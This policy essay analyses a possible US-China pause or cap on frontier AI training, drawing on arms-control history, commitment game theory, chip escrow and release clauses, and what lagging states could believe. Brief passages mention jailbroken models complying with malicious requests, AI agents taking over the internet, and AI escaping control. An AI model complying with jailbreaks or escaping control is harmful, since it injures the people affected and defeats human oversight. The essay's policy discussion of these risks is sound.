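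Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress comes from its own work rather than from copying. Its steady lag since 2023 is consistent with copying, since a laboratory with far fewer chips should otherwise have fallen further behind each year. But copying alone cannot explain how K3 came first in one coding test. According to ChinaTechNews, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 also topped a ranking of agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. The middle row seems the most plausible, but it is a guess.

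If both sides pause, whether China catches up depends on the rule they agree to. A rule that everyone stops where they are would preserve the seven-month gap for as long as the rule lasted. A ceiling at the leader's present level would let China develop equally capable models, though the leader would still have more chips to run them. Beijing would care more about which rule applied than about how long the pause lasted.

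### The case for a narrower gap, and the case against

A state that has caught up has less reason to complain that a limit freezes the leader's advantage. If American and Chinese models are equally good on the day everyone stops, neither country loses its position by stopping. If China were a year or two behind, it would be giving up the chance to close the gap. On this reasoning, the gap of three to eight months measured in 2026 is a better starting point for a mutual limit than a wide American lead would be.

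China's conduct in talks gives some support to the worry that a pause would let trailing states catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Washington sent technical experts to the only official AI safety dialogue of the Biden years, in 2024, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. It concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to close the gap. A Chinese diplomat could reply that the controls were the one subject on which the United States had something to offer. Either way, China seems unlikely to discuss limits seriously while it thinks they are meant to keep it behind.

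The opposing argument is that a company seven months ahead can spend some of that time on testing, while a company one week ahead cannot. Anthropic argues that a close race would push firms on both sides to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that, under a common jailbreaking method, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

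Those figures cover models already on the market, and a Chinese lab with more time and chips might do better. But the concern about the number of firms is sound, because a one-sided pause that brought three Chinese companies up to the frontier would leave more firms able to make a dangerous model, and all of them would have to agree to the next limit. Sullivan, who wants the United States to stay ahead, worries most about a "race to the bottom" in which neither country takes safety measures because each is trying to beat the other.

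A narrower gap therefore helps answer the charge of entrenchment but may hurt safety unless the limit takes effect before a trailing state catches up. That favours a ceiling agreed in advance over a one-sided pause made in the hope that others will join later.

### Widening the lead first

Some Americans want to do the reverse and negotiate after pulling further ahead. Anthropic proposes building a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. The argument is that a state agrees to a mutual pause when the alternative is a race it is losing, so giving it chips beforehand removes its motive to sign. A Townhall columnist argues in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that American leverage now makes a deal possible.

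Widening the lead before pausing takes time, and the leader cannot slow down while doing it. If new controls halved the follower's speed from the first day, the gap would grow by half a month each month, so a seven-month lead would reach 12 months after ten months and 24 months after nearly three years. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, there may be no time to widen the lead first.

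Bauschard raises another danger, that China might act before a large American lead becomes permanent. He cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects. This is speculative, but the policy depends on China staying calm and drawing the conclusion Washington wants.

It would also confirm the entrenchment charge to other governments, because a leading state that says it must get further ahead before discussing restraint is asking them to trust it when it will need them least.

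Some proposals are milder. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that Washington sell China chips matched to the quality of those China makes itself, and so hold a fixed advantage in compute. When the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that selling millions of them could upend the race, while selling them slowly and using each shipment as leverage would change much less. Both approaches would give China some chips immediately. But Japan came to resent the naval ratio it accepted in 1922, which suggests that China might come to resent a fixed ratio in compute.

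Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein start from that difficulty, so they would threaten to restrict trade, most obviously in chips, to win a mutual deal. Anthropic sees the lead as worth having in itself, whereas Salib and Goldstein would give up that pressure in exchange for a limit on both countries.

Pressure of this kind worked on Japan, which accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because it would have done worse in an open race. But a threat makes refusal less attractive without improving the terms, so the agreement would still need to offer China a route to equality, for example through a common ceiling. China would also have to believe that the chip restrictions would end once it signed, and it has little reason to, because Washington has tightened and loosened its chip rules several times in four years.

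### Does arms control need equals?

Mahmood claims that arms control works only between equals or where the weaker side accepts its disadvantage. If that were true, most of these plans would fail. The nuclear treaties, along with the earlier cases, are a good test of the claim.

| Agreement | Balance at the time | What it fixed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan behind | Unequal fleets | Japan ended it from 1936 |
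| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States had several times as many warheads | The same ban for all on tests above ground or under water | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states had tested, the rest had not | Permanent inequality | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Soviet Union ahead in missiles, United States in warheads | Unequal numbers of launchers | Ran its five years |
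| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly equal | Equal limits on missile defences | United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union had more of these missiles | Zero for both | Lapsed in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | United States somewhat ahead | Equal ceilings | Expired in 2026 |

The second half of the claim covers so much that it is hard to refute. If unequal states sign an unequal treaty, the weaker one has by definition accepted a disadvantage. Only a stronger state accepting terms that reduce its superiority would contradict the claim, and that has happened on a limited scale. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. At the first data exchange under New START, in February 2011, Russia already had 1,537 deployed warheads, below the limit of 1,550, while the United States had 1,800 and had to make cuts. Neither treaty ended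 a state's overall lead, so they do not refute the narrower claim that a stronger state will not give up that lead.

SALT shows that limits need not be exactly equal. The 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted this because it had roughly twice as many warheads and more bombers, neither of which the agreement counted. But the US Senate insisted that later treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. SALT II set equal totals in 1979, and the Senate never voted on it.

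An AI agreement could balance different strengths in the same way. Bauschard asks "Lead in what?" about the AI race and notes that one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories and hospitals. The United States could accept equality in models because it would still have far more chips, and China could accept fewer chips if it led in manufacturing. Each government could then point its critics to the area where it leads.

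The nuclear test ban is the most useful precedent for a limit on dangerous training. Although the United States was far ahead in 1963, both superpowers stopped testing above ground because fallout harmed everyone and the same rule applied to each. Both kept testing underground, so neither gave up its weapons programme. A rule against one plainly dangerous activity seems to need less parity than a rule that divides up a stock. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that pacing requires shared self-interest, not trust.

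China's own record is less encouraging. It has long refused substantive nuclear arms control while holding a smaller arsenal, which fits the parity claim better than any of the treaties in the table. The Townhall columnist told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Soviet Union had reached rough equality before it signed, so if that remark reflects official thinking, catching up might not be enough to bring China to an agreement.

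### States with no frontier developer

A pause cannot help Barbados catch up in building models, because the country has no AI laboratory. García Herrero (2026) writes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down, and that the rest of the world, including Europe, is outside the conversation. Most governments would still be outside it if the two did slow down.

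Trailing states are much closer to the frontier as users of AI than as developers. A ministry in Nairobi can download the same Chinese model weights as anyone else, about three months after an American company first sells a model of that quality. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. He regards the spread of Chinese AI through the developing world as a loss for the West, but it gives the countries concerned a second supplier.

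Free weights do not bring independence, however. Kimi K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer and needs specialised data-centre chips, and American firms make almost all of them. Moonshot charges three dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) to use it, which is more than some versions of the leading American models cost.

A one-sided American pause would probably benefit these users. Chinese companies would keep releasing models, and the gap between what a Kenyan hospital could download and what an American one could buy would shrink, perhaps to nothing. A mutual pause would also help them if Chinese firms could still develop models up to the agreed limit and release the weights. It would hurt them if the two governments also agreed to stop the release of weights, which they might well do because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The lagging states would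 then lose their cheapest access to AI through an agreement between the only two countries that don't need that access.

A pause at the frontier would barely affect many useful applications of AI. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers. A pause would not slow such projects, but it would not bring them the chips and engineers they lack either.

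## Which commitments lagging states could believe

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, so other governments have to guess what each state would gain by breaking its promise later, when that state may be much stronger. Game theorists judge such a promise by whether keeping it will still be in the state's interest when the time comes.

### Tied hands, sunk costs and shifts in power

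Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways a government can make its commitments credible. It can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it later if it does not follow through, such as making a public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking. It can also sink costs by spending money up front, such as by mobilising troops. In his model, governments do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war somewhat more likely.

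Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows why a promise can fail even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 70 per cent chance in a few years. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of the remaining 80, or 48. If it waits, the rising state can expect 56 from fighting, so it will leave the declining state no more than 44.

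Splitting the territory equally would be better for both states than a war today. But once the rising state is strong, it has no reason to leave its neighbour half. The neighbour knows this, so it fights while it can. For patient states, this happens when the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. Here 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2.

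Few lagging states could fight the United States, but all of them can refuse to sign, and some can hide chips or steal models. Powell's reasoning suggests they would do these things before the gap grew.

In the model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power, as they do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. For AI, this favours limits on compute over promises to use AI well, because limits on compute can prevent the shift in power.

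### What the United States could do to reassure its rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to advanced AI. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming military superiority. If it cannot, a frightened rival might start a war to stop it from gaining that superiority.

They address a narrower question than fairness to lagging states. By restraint they mean that the United States would not abuse its power, so it could keep building more powerful AI. They also argue from the danger of a preventive war, which gives the United States a reason to reassure China but not Kenya.

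They sort costly signals by when the state pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost, such as mobilising troops | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that it recovers by keeping its word |
| It pays later | Instalment cost, such as maintaining a base abroad | Tied hands, such as a reputation that it loses by breaking its word |

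Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10. An aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would pay up to 10 in advance to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate. A rival that sees Washington pay 10 therefore learns nothing about which government it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

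A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works differently. If the penalty exceeds 50, even an aggressive government would hold back, so rivals would not need to know its intentions. Patell and Guest see two problems with this approach.

- Power may grow until no penalty deters. If AI raised the gain from domination to 500, a penalty of 60 would be trivial. A state that dominated all others might also stop caring about its reputation, and its voters might not punish it for breaking promises to foreign rivals.
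- Intentions may change. A restrained government can lose an election, and power can change the people who hold it. If a rival thinks that losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad as a war, a chance of more than one in ten that a later American government will turn aggressive is enough to make war look better, unless the penalty would stop that government too.

The second difficulty is an obvious one for a country that elects a president every four years.

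A "foreclosure guarantee" would avoid both by removing the option to defect. The United States might build only AI systems that cannot design new weapons, or that refuse to help attack another country even when the government orders them to. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check every known system and satisfy themselves that no secret ones existed, which would mean tracking much of the compute in the United States. An AI that does ordinary research could still discover something with military uses, and a system that kept to its limits could help build a successor without them. Permanent limits would also make it harder for people to correct an AI's goals, an ability that safety researchers want to keep.

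Patell and Guest suggest several weaker measures for the near future, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. They think these measures together might be enough to reassure rivals who were unsure whether American superiority was coming, but that rivals who were certain of it would be very hard to reassure.

### What Ukraine received for its warheads

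When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had some 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than any country except Russia and the United States. Moscow kept the launch codes, but the warheads still gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In November 1994 the Ukrainian parliament agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on condition that the nuclear powers gave Ukraine security guarantees in a legal document, according to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*.

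Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine on 5 December 1994. In its six points, printed in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to seek help from the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression with nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. The memorandum did not provide for inspectors or penalties, and none of the three promised to defend Ukraine.

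These were not the guarantees that Ukraine had demanded, as Euromaidan Press (2014) pointed out after Russia seized Crimea. The English title uses the weaker word "assurances", but the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian texts use the word for guarantees.

The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia attacked in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls this a gross violation of Russia's commitments. Britain and the United States did not break the memorandum, because they had never promised to fight. On its thirtieth anniversary, President Zelensky said that "a mere signature" does not provide security, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Not a single day did this document work* (2024). His foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, later posted that Ukraine trusts "the strength of our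 army and weapons", as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*. The same distrust affects the peace talks, which Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025) expects to depend largely on how others would protect Ukraine.

Ukraine might have done no better by keeping its nuclear weapons. It could not easily have used them, and it would have lost Western support. But it gave them up within two years and could not get them back, while the other signatories had to keep their promises indefinitely. A lagging state that gave up its large chips or chip factories in exchange for a promise of future access to AI would be in the same position.

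### Seven commitments, from weak to strong

The ranking below orders commitments by how believable they would be to a lagging state. A believable commitment may still be a bad bargain for that state, since a perfectly enforced freeze at five to one would fix that ratio more firmly than a loosely enforced one.

| Commitment, weakest first | Who could offer it today | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
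| Declaration of intent | Any government | Almost nothing |
| Duty to negotiate | Any government, with others or through the UN | Washington's hostility to global rules |
| Dated numerical cap | The United States and China together | Fear of falling behind, and the US Senate |
| Cap that foreign inspectors can check | The same two | The secrecy of companies and armed forces, and the Senate |
| Destruction before others are bound | Either leader alone, for its own chips | The cost, and the owners' resistance |
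| Chips under joint control | A leader and a host country | Fear of seizure, and locks that engineers have not finished |
| Inspected cap that releases others if a leader defaults | The parties to a treaty | Fear of false alarms and of a sudden race |

A declaration of intent is the least believable commitment because a state gives up nothing by making it and nobody can say exactly when the state has broken it. Washington and Beijing have already declared that humans should control AI. A duty to negotiate is slightly more believable, since others can see who stays away from the talks. But a state can meet such a duty for a long time without producing a result, as the nuclear powers' disarmament pledge shows.

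A dated cap makes clear what would count as a breach. If the United States agreed that no company would train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP after 1 January 2028, a leaked document could prove a breach. Lagging states could more readily believe a commitment to admit inspectors, because they would not have to wait for a leak.

#### The Senate and the companies

An American president needs two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty, so 34 senators can block one. Congress can instead approve an agreement by joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house, as it did with the SALT I limits on missiles in 1972. A president can also make some agreements alone, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, but his successor left it in 2018. A lagging state might reasonably prefer a treaty, because senators who have voted for a limit are less likely to support a president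 who abandons it.

Ratification does much less to prevent withdrawal. The Supreme Court declined in 1979 to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and later presidents left the ABM and INF treaties without a Senate vote. Congress can make withdrawal harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI treaty would bind the United States about as tightly as its constitution allows.

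Companies would resist inspection because records proving that a training run stayed below the cap may also reveal how they train their models. Patell and Guest point out that the government also wants secrecy, to keep rivals from learning how to build more capable systems. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators does not extend to foreign officials.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, three months before the 95 to 0 vote on climate limits. It lets international inspectors into private American chemical plants, though owners may cover sensitive equipment. The American chemical industry supported the convention, which made ratification much easier. But Congress let the president refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds, and a lagging state would have to keep a similar exception out of an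 AI treaty.

#### Destruction, shared chips and release

Destruction is more credible to lagging states than inspection when the leader carries it out before anyone else has to sign. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons first and relied on promises afterwards. Here the leader would act first, so a lagging state would have lost nothing if talks collapsed.

By Patell and Guest's reasoning, shredding chips is a sunk cost and is little evidence of the leader's intentions. Shredding matters because it reduces what the leader can do, so it deserves this place in the ranking only if the leader destroys a large share of its chips and also stops buying replacements. Shredding a token 100,000 chips would rank below a dated cap. The American government would probably also have to compensate the chips' owners.

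Joint control is better still, because it lets other states threaten the leader for as long as the agreement lasts. Patell and Guest describe an escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds an asset until the owner has met its obligations. The United States would put many of its chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

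In the earlier hypothetical, the leader had 100 units of compute and the follower had 20. Suppose the leader places 40 of its units in a host country. While it keeps its word, it can use all 100. If it defaults and the host destroys the chips, it has 60 left, and its advantage falls from 5:1 to 3:1. If the host instead lends the chips to the follower, both have 60. The leader might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so as it broke the agreement, before the host could react.

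Finke mentions a version in which states hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. This would not depend on where the chips are located, but it needs secure hardware that is not ready.

Release ranks highest because the other states can carry out the penalty themselves. If a leader trained a model above the cap, every other party could do the same without asking permission. The general law of treaties already allows something like this after a serious breach, but the other parties to a multilateral treaty normally have to agree unanimously to end the treaty. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is an older precedent. It let a party exceed its limits if it thought shipbuilding by an outside power threatened its security.

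The Iran deal shows how to keep a veto from blocking the penalty. Under a 2015 Security Council resolution, if a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not prevent this with a veto, which would only block the vote to keep the sanctions lifted. France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could work the same way: limits on the followers would lapse 30 days after a supported complaint unless a majority of followers voted to keep them.

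Under a release clause, a false alarm could start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. Patell and Guest raise this problem for automatic penalties in general, and they also warn that a powerful state could manipulate any mechanism for halting the penalty. Leaving the vote to followers reduces the risk of manipulation more than the risk of a false alarm. A release clause also does little for a state with no chips, which would value shared control of real machines more.

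### Leaving the agreement and relaxing it

Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed included a test for deciding that it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member leaves. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons requires twelve months, but a state at war remains bound until the fighting ends.

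Finke distinguishes relaxing a cap on training, which raises the limit, from ending it. He recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice.

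This is sensible given how little anyone knows about what would make further development safe. But a leader that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal until the five years ran out. Finke considers letting a subset of members approve the conditions. That would solve the problem, but if the subset were the United States and China, the two leaders would set the conditions for everyone else. Followers would do better if limits on them loosened first, for example if a state with few chips could build up to an agreed level before the leaders resumed larger runs.

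Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than those in almost three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. He chose it with outside competitors in mind, not to protect the weaker members from the stronger ones.

An early exit by the leader harms a follower much more than a follower's early exit harms the leader. Suppose again that the leader has 100 units and the follower 20, and that the next generation of models takes 200 unit-months to train. The leader would need two months to train it and the follower ten.

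| Terms when the leader gives notice | Leader's model ready | Follower's model ready |
|---|---|---|
| Four months, with the follower bound until they end | Month 6 | Month 14 |
| Four months, with the follower free at once | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| Eight months, with the follower free at once | Month 10 | Month 10 |

If the follower leaves instead, the leader can give notice on the same day and still finish eight months earlier, so the leader needs little protection. The follower may have spent years not buying chips because of the agreement, and it cannot order enough in four months to catch up. A fair treaty would therefore require longer notice from states with more compute and release the others from the cap on the day a leader gives notice. This would be less safe, since followers would start training while the leader was still under the cap, and a state that changed its mind about leaving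 might find the race already under way.

Japan's notice of withdrawal ended the Washington Naval Treaty for every party, so there is precedent for releasing all parties when one leaves. But Japan was a weaker party, and the stronger ones had the shipyards to respond.

### What would persuade China

China can retaliate, watch the United States with its own intelligence services and train competitive models, so it could make good use of inspection rights and a release clause. Its main doubt is about chips. Mark Beall, the Townhall columnist, met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in Beijing in 2026. He writes that they all complained about export controls, limits on renting compute remotely and American blacklists of Chinese companies, in that order, and then asked to discuss risk management instead of competition.

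Beall favors coordinating with Beijing on a narrow set of dangers while tightening export controls. Chinese officials might accept help against runaway AI on those terms, but they would hardly believe that a cap on training was meant to treat them as equals.

A promise to lift the controls one day would resemble the Budapest assurances. A deal carried out in instalments would be easier to trust. Washington could license a fixed amount of compute every quarter in which inspectors found China below the cap, and China could open more data centres to inspection every quarter in which the chips arrived. Neither side would risk much at any one step. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student's runner-up entry in an essay contest, argues that export controls have strengthened Beijing's determination to rely on its own industry, so the offer may already be worth less than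 it was. The essay is more hopeful about enforcement, because perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries hold nearly all frontier compute and models.

China's commitments would also have to be credible. Beijing can ratify a treaty far more quickly than Washington, but it has no independent courts or free press to expose a breach, so its signature alone would be weaker evidence that it will comply. American senators would probably insist on more inspectors in China than Beijing would want.

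### What would persuade states with no frontier developer

Barbados cannot threaten to train a large model if the United States breaks its commitments, and it has no satellites to look for hidden data centres. A bargain between the United States and China could therefore be credible to Beijing and still leave Barbados with nothing it could enforce.

A lagging state can believe a commitment when it already holds what was promised. If a leading state changed its mind, the lagging state would still benefit, at least for a while, from chips delivered before it signed, money paid into a fund in advance and engineers already in training. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries half the seats on the committee that runs its fund, and so some control over the promised money. A promise of access to a company's model over the internet is much less credible, since the company or its government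 can switch it off.

Joint control would give these states an opportunity to host the chips. If the leader's 40 units stood in five countries, it would have to pressure or attack all five to recover them all. A host such as Kenya or Brazil would gain influence it now lacks, and its universities could use some of the machines in return. But a poor host might give in to a threat to cut aid, and a close ally of the leader might never enforce the penalty. The followers would therefore have to choose the hosts, or at least consent to the choice.

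India and France lie between these cases. Both have engineers and some compute, so a right to resume training would be useful to them within a few years, and they would probably ask for it before they asked for aid.

### Why would a leader agree?

The objection is that leaders can give weak assurances but have little reason to offer strong ones. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, finds that governments avoid tying their hands even when scholars think it would help them. He studied commitments to go to war, where governments fear that a binding promise will draw them into the wrong war. A government that accepts a strict cap on AI similarly fears being unable to respond if a rival cheats. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept escrow or automatic penalties.

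They reply that reassurance serves the state that gives it. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of trying to win a nuclear war, because a frightened Soviet Union was dangerous. That is a good reason to make concessions to China, but not to Barbados, which poses no such danger.

A better reply for lagging states is that the leaders will need their consent. Training becomes more efficient every year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today might take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a few middle powers can already train above 10²⁴. A cap that binds only the two leaders would soon fail, and each year they would need the consent of more countries to keep it working.

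The leaders could try to compel those countries with a chip embargo instead. But an embargo would need the help of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, none of which has a seat on the two-member council in MIRI's draft. Those governments could demand better terms for everyone in return for their help, though they have mostly followed Washington so far.

The strongest clauses also burden an honest leading state less than they appear to. If it keeps its word, it goes on using its chips abroad and nobody invokes the release clause. It still risks a false accusation, so the rules on evidence and voting should be negotiated carefully. A leading state that refuses even to discuss such terms gives other governments some reason to think it wants to be able to break the agreement.
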